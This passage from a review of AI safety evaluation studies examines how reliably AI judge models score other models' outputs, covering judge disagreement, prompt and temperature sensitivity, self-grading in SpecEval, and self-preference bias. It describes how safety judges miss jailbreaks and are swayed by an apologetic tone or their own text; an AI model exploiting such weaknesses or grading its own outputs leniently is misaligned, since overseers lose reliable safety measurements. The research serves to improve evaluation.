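Subject matter affects how much a judge misses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators and compared their result with human labels on 600 examples. The combined result matched the human labels on 89.0% of examples but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If two models each had a true unsafe rate of 20%, with all of one model's unsafe responses in biology and all of the other's in cybersecurity, their measured rates would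 be about 13% and 18%, ignoring false alarms.

Some disagreements between judges come from different criteria rather than errors. When Wan and colleagues asked a Llama model to write fake news, it produced an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model did what the request asked and whether the output could plausibly hurt anyone. If a rubric doesn't specify which of these to assess, the criterion depends on the judge. Of the 76 studies of attacks on AI models that they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

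People disagree about such cases too. In Afrasyab's sample, one clinician approved of 52% of the answers and the other of 70%. The choice of clinician therefore moved the score by 18 points, about as much as the choice of AI judge, where approval rates ranged from 66% to 84%.

Disagreement between judges may affect some models' scores far more than others'. Afrasyab had the four judges score all 200 answers, 50 from each of four models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of overconfident answers stayed between 6% and 10%, and it ranked safest under all four judges. GPT-5.5's rate was 14% when it judged itself and 36% when Gemini 3.5 Flash judged it, which moved it from second place to last. That difference is only 11 of 50 answers, and when GPT-5.5 was the judge, one answer separated second place from third.

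### Same judge model, different instructions

Changing the judge's prompt can change the score substantially, even when the judge model stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares 12 versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to score responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful varied from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, a 24.2-point range, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points.

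The judge had to assess each claim in a response separately in half of the prompts and give one overall verdict in the other half. Half of all the prompts also gave it the role of an expert. These deliberate differences mattered less than small changes in phrasing. Among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role, the largest swing was still 20.1 points.

Most of the movement came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate swung by 39.6 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the test, so this category could move the total by about ten points. No other category swung by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not move at all. Deciding whether a close paraphrase of a song lyric is a violation can be hard, and the judge's answer seems to depend on small cues in the prompt. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every version, but models in the middle of the ranking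 often traded places. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which version was most accurate.

Zhang also split the 12 prompts among three different judge models and found a similar maximum swing, 25.0 points. GLM-5 seemed much stricter than the others, but its prompts had also produced the highest rates when Sonnet used them, so the strictness may have come from the prompts' wording.

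The cutoff also matters when a judge gives a score instead of a yes or no. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did. With another prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the cutoff hardly mattered because GPT-4o gave almost every response a score near 0 or 10.

### One judge, run repeatedly

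The same judge can give different verdicts on the same output. The rate at which this happens sets a noise floor. If two judges differ by less than one judge differs from itself, the difference between them may be only noise. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set the judge's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single borderline item reached about 50%, the rate expected from coin tosses.

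Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully solve the problem, although testers often assume it does. In Tamba's tests it reduced the reversals, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even with settings that force the model to pick its most likely next token every time. Newer Claude Opus models no longer accept a temperature setting.

Tamba chose items near the decision boundary, so these figures are weak evidence about the average output. Reversals also affect a total score less than a single verdict, because those in opposite directions mostly cancel. Suppose that 10% of outputs are borderline, roughly the share on which Wan and colleagues' methods split, and that the judge is equally likely to give either verdict on each. Two runs would then usually differ by less than 1.5 percentage points in a test with 1,000 outputs, and by less than 0.8 with 3,150. On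 that assumption, the 1.93-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably a real difference between the judges, though not a large one. Zhang's 24-point swing is far too large to be rerun noise.

### SpecEval: a different judge for each developer

The studies above kept the outputs fixed, whereas *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) deliberately changes the judge along with the model being tested. SpecEval tests whether models comply with specifications, which several AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave. It covers 16 models from six developers, but Ahmed and colleagues found suitable specifications for only three of the developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

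GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and the final set has 20 for each statement in each specification. The model being tested answered each prompt, and a judge model decided whether the answer complied with the statement. For the main result, one model from each developer both answered the prompts and judged the answers, using that developer's own specification.

| Developer | Subject and judge | Specification | Prompts | Self-graded compliance |
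|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude's constitution, 49 statements | 980 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Model Spec, 46 statements | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sparrow rules, 23 statements | 460 | 0.64 |

The subject, the judge and the rules all change from one row to the next. A model might score higher because it behaves better, because it is a more lenient judge, or because its developer wrote rules that are easier to follow.

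The wording of a rule can greatly affect scores. One statement in OpenAI's specification requires the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer only generic advice and disclaim expertise. In one test prompt, a user asks for detailed CPR instructions because a friend is unconscious beside a pool. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 all gave the instructions, and every judge marked all three as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues attribute such low scores to the rule's wording, since CPR is what would prevent the harm.

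SpecEval uses self-grading to test consistency. Earlier research had asked whether a model approves of its own answers when it later checks them. SpecEval adds the developer's specification as a third element. It argues that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules according to the developer's own judge. By this standard, a low score shows that the rules, the model's behaviour and the model's judgment don't fit together, though not which of them is at fault. A high score is weaker evidence, since a lenient judge could produce it.

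Ahmed and colleagues also had all three judges score every model, and describe the averages as "not very different" from the self-graded scores. Most judges' scores were within 0.05 of the three-judge average, but on some combinations of model and specification two judges differed by more than 0.09. That is larger than the 0.057 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so the self-graded scores alone are weak evidence of which ranks higher. Google's last place is harder to attribute to the judging, because Gemini was the most lenient judge overall and slightly favoured its own answers.

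Averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove the differences between specifications, which requires holding the specification fixed as well. Ahmed and colleagues report that Anthropic's models were more compliant overall even on OpenAI's specification, so easier rules don't fully explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Three people labelled the same 60 answers, but their agreement was close to chance, so their labels could not settle which judge was right. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the rarity of non-compliant answers.

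### Do developers re-score their older models?

A developer that replaces its judge can keep old and new results comparable by having the new judge score the older model's answers. This is fairly cheap if the answers are on file. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of the safety layers that companies add around models, switched judges from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini partway through. It re-scored every stored response without querying the tested models again, and its conclusions held under both judges.

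In its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), Google says it refined its automated safety evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives, and warns that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier Gemini cards. The card reports changes as small as 0.02 percentage points, on a measure of the tone of refusals. A change of judge could easily move a score by more than that, so the figure is informative only if Google ran both models through the improved evaluations. Google's statement that it computed the results with these evaluations suggests that it did.

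OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a "new suite of alignment evaluations" and describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the comparison uses the new suite, OpenAI must have tested GPT-5.6 Sol again, because that model's original results could not have included the suite. Scores can also change after publication. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It noted the same day that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations.

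Anthropic compares its models with an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, an investigator model tests the subject model in 2,300 simulated sessions, and a separate judge model scores the subject's behaviour on about 30 dimensions.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a range of the audit's measures. When it later released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the model was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore ranked above Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both times. If Anthropic re-scored all of them with a new judge, this agreement would be evidence that the order is robust, but if it carried over the old scores, the order could not have changed.

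None of these statements from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic shows that the developer uses its newest model as the judge. Anthropic's ExploitGym test remains the clearest case of self-grading by a developer.

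## Are more capable models more accurate judges of safety?

More capable models are usually better judges of answers to maths, knowledge and coding questions, where there is a correct answer to compare with. For safety the evidence is mixed, and no scaling curve reliably predicts a judge's accuracy from its size or release date.

A "better judge" can mean one that detects more unsafe outputs, raises fewer false alarms, or gives the same verdict each time it judges the same output. A new judge can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another. A single accuracy figure combines the first two and does not measure the third.

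### Questions with a correct answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge saw a question and two unlabelled answers, one of its own and one from another model, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. Every judge's answers were paired with answers from the same seven models. Because judges often prefer whichever answer comes first, each pair was shown in both orders, and contradictory choices were counted as ties.

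The questions were 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of short programming tasks. Chen and colleagues measured judging accuracy only on pairs of answers where exactly one was correct. Models that did better on the questions were also more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for programming, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

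The design of the test probably explains some of this correlation. A strong model usually has the correct answer, so it could get a high score by always choosing its own. Against the weakest opponent, Llama 3.2 1B, the largest Qwen model judged 98% of the maths pairs correctly, but it chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong. It would have scored at least as well by choosing its own answer in every pair.

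Pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong are therefore a better test of judging. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models tended to do worse on these pairs. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 family, averaged over the seven opponents.

| Qwen2.5 size | Maths: judging accuracy | Maths: prefers own wrong answer | Knowledge: judging accuracy | Knowledge: prefers own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
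| 3B | 54% | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| 7B | 83% | 57% | 61% | 64% |
| 14B | 74% | 60% | 72% | 68% |
| 32B | 91% | 71% | 76% | 76% |
| 72B | 92% | 86% | 78% | 74% |

The largest model made fewer mistakes than the small ones but was less likely to recognise those it made. Its 86% is less precise than it looks, because it gives each opponent equal weight even though there were few cases in which the model was wrong and a weak opponent was right. The figure was 100% against five opponents but about 50% against the two strongest, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The pattern was also weaker in other model families and on programming tasks. Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong maths answers 34% of the time, less often than the smallest Qwen model. Such choices may reflect favouritism, or the model may be making the same mistake twice.

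Judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. In the main experiment they had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out a check of the working. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen2.5 7B reason step by step first, the rate at which it preferred its own wrong maths answers fell from 57% to 19%. For the 32B model it fell only from 71% to 56%. A version of the 32B model trained for long reasoning had a rate of 35%, but it was judging its own answers, not the 32B model's, so the comparison is less clean. Reasoning helped less on knowledge questions, where the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48% to 41%, perhaps because thinking longer does not supply a missing fact.

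Safety judges mostly score other models' outputs, but this experiment did not test that. The judge also compared two answers, whereas in most safety tests it assesses one output at a time.

### Accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on single outputs, mostly from other models. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback stands in for unsafe output, most judges had a false-alarm rate below 4% and a detection rate below 25%.

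A model's general Elo rating did not predict how well it rejected bad feedback. The website Chatbot Arena calculates this rating from people's votes between pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship model at the time, had the highest detection rate, at 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge. The team's own summary, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, describes the usual judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

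A judge that approves almost everything can still look accurate, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that rate, a judge that catches 25% of invalid feedback and wrongly flags 4% of valid feedback is right 91% of the time and reports that 5.6% of the feedback is invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches more than twice as much invalid feedback, but its error rates would make it right only 82% of the time. It would report that 19% of the feedback is invalid, which is much further from the true rate. A developer who replaced the first judge with Gemini would see the reported failure rate more than triple, even though the feedback stayed the same.

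More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no vote among them could have caught it. Judging safety differs from reviewing feedback on code, where a reviewer can check the facts by reading the program. But a safety judge that misses most of the rare bad outputs would look equally accurate.

### Size and human verdicts on safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested safety judgments directly. They gave 11 judges 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The judges had to choose the safer response or call a tie, as trained annotators had done. The judges agreed with the annotators on 62% to 71% of all pairs, but no judge reached 60% on self-harm.

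The table compares the larger and smaller model in each family. The two middle columns show how much an apology or the order of the two responses could change a model's share of wins.

| Family (larger / smaller) | Agreement with humans | Shift from an apology (points) | Shift from order (points) | Verdicts changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B / 8B) | 71% / 66% | 6 / 12 | 18 / 4 | 4.2% / 0.3% |
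| Claude 3 (Sonnet / Haiku) | 70% / 66% | 4 / 10 | 16 / 29 | 0.1% / 0.9% |
| Mistral (Large / 8x7B) | 68% / 65% | 1 / 5 | 12 / 1 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o (full / mini) | 68% / 69% | 13 / 12 | 15 / 23 | 3.1% / 1.6% |
| Command R (Plus / R) | 62% / 62% | 1 / 8 | 13 / 0 | 0.7% / 1.6% |

According to one passage in the paper, smaller models always agreed less with humans, but the results show this in only three of the five families, by three to five points. Some of the disagreement between judges and humans may also come from different standards, since the annotators had a detailed rubric and special training, while the judges had brief instructions and two examples.

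The apology experiments tested whether judges respond to an answer's content or its tone. In the first, two responses gave the same harmful material, but one began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, while Command R Plus showed almost no preference. In the second, more realistic experiment, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's responses. That model's share of wins rose by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Only Command R marked the apologetic model down.

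An effect like this produces differential error, because some models apologise more than others. If an older model apologised before partly complying with a request and its successor did not, a judge like GPT-4 Turbo would tend to rate the successor as less safe. Larger judges were less sensitive to the apology in four of the five model families, but the GPT-4 models were among the most sensitive. In three families, larger judges were more affected by the order of the responses. Order matters less for most safety tests, which label one output at a time.

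Consistency was not clearly related to model size. With temperature set to 0, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts on a rerun and the small Mistral model changed none. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall share of wins moved by less than one percentage point.

Combining judges did not solve these problems either. A panel of the larger models agreed with the annotators 71% of the time, the same as Llama 3 70B on its own. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose another panel so that its members' biases would offset each other. It was less sensitive to apologies than most single judges, but apologies still affected its judgments.

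### Understanding a text and applying a rule

Safety verdicts depend on norms as well as knowledge. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) divides a judge's task into two steps. The judge first works out what a text means, including what kind of harm it involves and how serious it is. It then applies the tester's rule about what counts as unsafe. A more capable model should be better at the first step, but in the second it may apply the standard it learned in training instead of the tester's rule.

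To test the first step, Alloula and colleagues used 194 English prompts that contain slang or refer to events after July 2024, close to the end of many judges' training data. For example, "learn Chinese" insults a sports player whose form is so bad that they may end up playing in China. Giving the judges a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised their average F1 score, which combines detection with precision, by 0.06. The explanations made weaker models such as Llama 3.1 70B competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester can therefore make up for some missing knowledge without changing the judge. Explanations did not consistently help with 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, probably because most judges already knew the local terms.

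To test the second step, Alloula and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed the definition of "unsafe". One definition allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sex. Another banned even neutral information about the harmful topics. They worked out the correct label under each definition from the topic and severity that human annotators had recorded for every prompt. On the multilingual prompts, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Removing the definition barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges had been using their own standard.

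The judges could follow an unusual rule when it had nothing to do with safety. Most of them correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of mainly sports texts when told to treat only ball sports as unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the new safety definitions but renamed "unsafe" and "safe" as categories 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original labels. Some of these changes were wrong. With the stricter definition, renaming the labels cut accuracy on one set of model responses from 68% to 49%.

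GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted most to a new definition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least. Both were leading models, so general capability probably does not explain the difference. A tester who replaces one judge with another can therefore change the scoring standard without changing a word of the rubric. A judge may keep applying the standard it learned in training even when a new rubric departs from it.

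Alloula and colleagues also tested whether more capable models agree more with human safety labels. They compared ten general-purpose models' judging scores with their scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following. Knowledge scores correlated with judging scores on two of the three safety datasets (average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68), but no measure predicted judging scores on all three. Instruction-following scores did not correlate significantly with judging scores on any of the datasets. The best judge on one dataset was often mediocre on another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku came first on the prompts with recent slang and close to last on the multilingual ones.

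They conclude that capability does not indicate judging ability, but their data do not support a claim that strong. With ten models, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.91. That range includes all three correlations Chen and colleagues found for maths, knowledge and programming. The link between capability and judging ability could be as strong for safety as for those tasks, or almost absent.

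### Measurements across sizes and generations

Recent comparisons of judges of different sizes give mixed results. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) had 20 models judge 2,123 conversations between users and Replika, an AI companion app. Each judge labelled each conversation with one of eight kinds of harm or "no harm". In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 53% for the 4B model to 76% for the 30B model, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 3% to 69%.

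Both could rise together because 78% of the conversations were harmful, so a judge that flagged more of them was right more often. The published figures imply that the 4B model put about 41% of the harmful conversations in the right category and the 30B model about 89%. In a test where nearly all outputs are safe, switching from the 4B to the 30B judge would sharply raise the reported unsafe rate.

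These two judges differed in reasoning as well as size, since the 4B model used a reasoning mode and the 30B model did not. With reasoning on, the 30B model's false-alarm rate was just 12%. But reasoning had little effect on false alarms in DeepSeek's V4 models, and it didn't reliably improve accuracy across the study.

Newer models were not clearly better either. GPT-4o, from 2024, had the highest accuracy, about 86%, with a false-alarm rate of 25%. The much newer GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. Small gaps like this are hard to interpret because of how Ren and colleagues built the dataset. They kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged, so even the harmless ones looked suspicious. A single annotator then chose the final labels after seeing the judges' predictions, which may have favoured judges that agreed with the majority.

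*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), a study of models that answer using retrieved documents, compared judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Human annotators rated 15% of a sample of 194 responses as dangerous. The paper reports that the largest judge came closest to this rate, overstating it by a factor of 2.1, while the smallest overstated it by a factor of 2.8 and the middle one by 3.7.

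A strong judge can do well when the question is narrow. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude model and a human annotator each judged whether 185 responses complied with a request in an unsafe way. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a useful check on that judge, but a result from one model doesn't show how accuracy changes with capability.

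There is even less evidence for agent transcripts, which record a model's actions as well as its words. No 2026 study seems to compare judges of different sizes against human labels on the same transcripts. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate a computer, had people check 216 transcripts, but only to assess one judge, DeepSeek-R1. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) draws on six sets of labelled transcripts, each with its own safety policy. Combining results from such datasets into one curve would mix differences in judging with differences in policy.

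A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions, which complicates comparisons between old and new judges. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of instructing AI graders on four benchmarks, including HarmBench. Giving the grader a single rubric reduced the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into separate criteria, did worse. If a developer upgrades the judge and also simplifies the prompt, any improvement in accuracy may be due more to the prompt than to the new model.

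The next table shows how each kind of judging performance changed as capability increased. A dash means the study did not report that quantity separately.

| Study | Overall accuracy or agreement | Detection | False alarms | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | rose | mostly fell for the judge's own wrong answers | – | – |
| Jain and colleagues | – | not predicted by Elo | highest for the best detector | – |
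| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | rose in three of five families | – | – | no pattern |
| Alloula and colleagues | no consistent pattern | – | – | – |
| Ren and colleagues (Qwen3) | rose | rose | rose | – |

### Estimating a judge's errors

A tester who can't predict a judge's error rates from its capability can try to measure them. Jain and colleagues developed a regression method for this, in which each of 14 models judges the outputs of all 14, including its own. This gives 196 reported rates, one for each pairing of judge and subject. The earlier formula relates each reported rate to the subject's true rate and the judge's two error rates, so there are 42 unknowns in total. A computer searches for the values that best fit the reported rates.

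The reported rates outnumber the unknowns but are not enough on their own to determine them. If every judge reports few bad outputs, the subjects may be good or the judges may all be lenient, and the formula can fit both explanations equally well. Jain and colleagues therefore add human labels for some of the subjects and penalise solutions that differ from the true rates and error rates implied by those labels.

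Without any human labels, the largest error in the estimated rates was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one subject made the method about as accurate as the best voting rule, which had a largest error of 2.8 points. That rule rejected an output if at least four of the 14 judges did. With five labelled subjects, the error fell to 1.2 points. Only six subjects had human labels, so each test with five labelled subjects could check the prediction for only one other. Labelling five subjects took about 200 hours of work.

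The method assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every subject, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. The method worked well for feedback on code, but it may fail where judges respond to tone or treat their own outputs differently. For example, the regression has no term for a judge that misses more unsafe outputs from a model that apologises a lot. If most of the judges share this weakness, the regression will overestimate that model's safety.

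## Is apparent self-preference favouritism or weak judging?

Self-preference is a judge favouring its own output by more than the output's quality warrants. This excess is hard to measure. A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because it can't identify the better one and guesses. Neither is favouritism, but early measurements could count both as self-preference.

The distinction matters when a model grades its own outputs. A weak judge also misses other models' unsafe outputs, so a tester can measure the weakness on any set of outputs. Favouritism affects only the judge's own outputs, so a judge could pass every check on other models' outputs and still grade its own too leniently.

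### Recognition or familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and answered separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The researchers warn that this correlation does not prove recognition causes the preference.

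Recognition was much weaker when the models assessed one summary at a time, as a judge does in most safety tests. In this setting, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it nearly always answered no when asked whether it had written a text, even when it had.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require recognition. They suggest that judges favour text that is familiar to them, and they measure familiarity by *perplexity*. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking among the likely ones. Perplexity is a measure of how unlikely a finished text is according to the model:

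PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives token i based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity would be 4, the same as when choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model tends to generate tokens it gives high probability.

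Wataoka and colleagues compared eight models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight. The researchers could calculate perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text, for six of the models. Four of those six favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, by about as much when another model had written it. If this preference explains the gap, a judge would also be lenient with other models that write the way it does. GPT-4's perplexities were not available, so the explanation remains untested on the model with the largest gap.

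### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model that picks its own answer may simply be right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, allow for this by subtracting an independent estimate of how often the judge's answers deserve to win. Three outside models act as "gold judges", and the DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold ones:

DBG = (judge's win rate for its own answers) − (gold judges' win rate for the same answers)

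For example, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B on 52.3% of questions, while Qwen won only 50.0% with Llama as the judge. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points, which means that it slightly undervalued its own answers even though it might seem to favour them. Llama's score is +4.5.

The gold judges make mistakes too. On 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance given their win rates.

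Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5B) and 2.1 points for the 14B model. They concluded that larger models are less biased and recommended them as judges.

### When the judge cannot tell which answer is better

A judge that tossed a coin could get the same score as that smallest model. To see why, let g be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better, m the share of those on which it votes for itself, and u the share of the remaining questions on which it wrongly does so. Then

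DBG = (1 − g) × u − g × (1 − m)

If a judge picks winners by coin toss, u and m are both 50%, and its DBG score is 50% minus g. If a tiny model judges this way and its own answers deserve to beat a 70B model's only 8% of the time (g = 8%), it gets a DBG score of 42 points without any favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. A model tends to judge badly on questions it can't answer, and those are the questions on which a vote for its own answer counts as bias. So they checked whether the judge makes the same mistake when another model wrote the bad answer:

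1. Take a question x on which the judge J gave a worse answer than an opponent R, according to an answer key or outside judges. Show J both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
2. Find another model, K, whose answer to the same question was also worse than R's.
3. Replace J's answer with K's, leave R's in place, and record the probability that J votes for K.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

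In symbols, with o for each model's answer and s_J for the probability that J votes for the first answer listed:

Δs = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) − s_J(x, o_K, o_R)

If a judge votes for its own bad answers 40% of the time and for other models' bad answers 38% of the time, only the difference of two percentage points might be favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders, average over all suitable stand-ins for K, and test whether the mean difference is above zero.

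They applied the control to 16 models and nine datasets from four earlier studies. All six results on translation and truthfulness stayed significantly above zero, as did 7 of 11 on knowledge questions but only 2 of 11 on maths. In the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'. This doesn't prove that they were biased against their own work, because GPT-4's stand-ins included newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and two summaries that both lose to the same opponent can still differ in quality.

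### What the 89.6% figure means

The study's best-known figure, 89.6%, has three published descriptions with different meanings. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most self-preference survived the control. According to the introduction, weak judging accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. According to the lay summary that the ICML conference published with *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, favouritism is absent from 89.6% of reported instances.

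The detailed results support the introduction. For 54 combinations of model and dataset, they list the percentage by which the control reduced each judge's vote for its own bad answers. The average reduction is 89.55% without the four news-summary results and 93.5% with them. The lay summary can't be right, because 28 of the 54 results are still significant.

Even the introduction's version is a little misleading as a share of a total, because the reduction exceeds 100% when a judge votes for its own bad answers less often than for other models' bad answers. Percentage points are clearer. Across the same 50 results, judges voted for their own bad answers 39% of the time on average, about five points more often than for other models' bad answers.

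### Does favouritism grow with model size?

The control reverses the finding that larger models are less biased. The table shows Qwen2.5 models judging answers to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The opponent is always Llama 3.1 70B. The middle column can be derived from the other two.

| Qwen2.5 size | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
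|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

Larger models voted for their own worse answers less often, which explains why the DBG score fell. But their mistakes about other models' answers fell faster, and the 32B judge was about twice as likely to choose a worse answer if it was its own. The two papers therefore reach opposite conclusions about size from much the same data, because one counts all errors in the judge's favour and the other counts only the excess. (Roytburg and colleagues cite *Beyond the Surface* as evidence that larger models favour themselves more, although it reported the opposite.)

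The smallest models voted almost at random, and random votes can't favour any model, so their near-zero excess is not evidence that they judge fairly.

This pattern could mislead a comparison between model sizes. Suppose, for illustration, that safety judges missed unsafe outputs as often as these judges voted for worse answers. The 7B model would catch 64% of its own unsafe outputs and the 32B model 78%. If both had a true unsafe rate of 20% and raised no false alarms, self-grading would give unsafe rates of 12.8% for the 7B model and 15.5% for the 32B, so the larger model would look less safe.

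Dividing each model's measured rate by its judge's detection rate on other models' outputs wouldn't correct the comparison, because the judges' error rates on those outputs don't hold for their own. The detection rates would be about 68% for the 7B judge and 90% for the 32B. Dividing by them would give 19.0% for the 7B model and 17.3% for the 32B, so the larger model would now look safer.

One model family on one dataset is weak evidence for such a pattern. Qwen's excess also rose with size on knowledge questions, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B, but it went up and down on maths and coding. The Llama models' excess rose with size on knowledge and coding but was slightly below zero on maths at every size. Gemma 2 9B had an excess of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval, almost twice that of Qwen 32B, so size is at most one of several influences.

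The stand-ins may also explain part of the trend. The largest model in a family often has weaker stand-ins, whose bad answers may be worse than its own, and a good judge would be right to vote for those less. Roytburg and colleagues checked this on maths, coding and knowledge questions by using only the two stand-ins closest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen 32B's average excess fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, and Qwen 72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9, with a standard error of 3.8. They describe the results as directionally consistent, and the excess still rises from 7B to 72B, but much of it disappeared for the two models that matter most to the trend.

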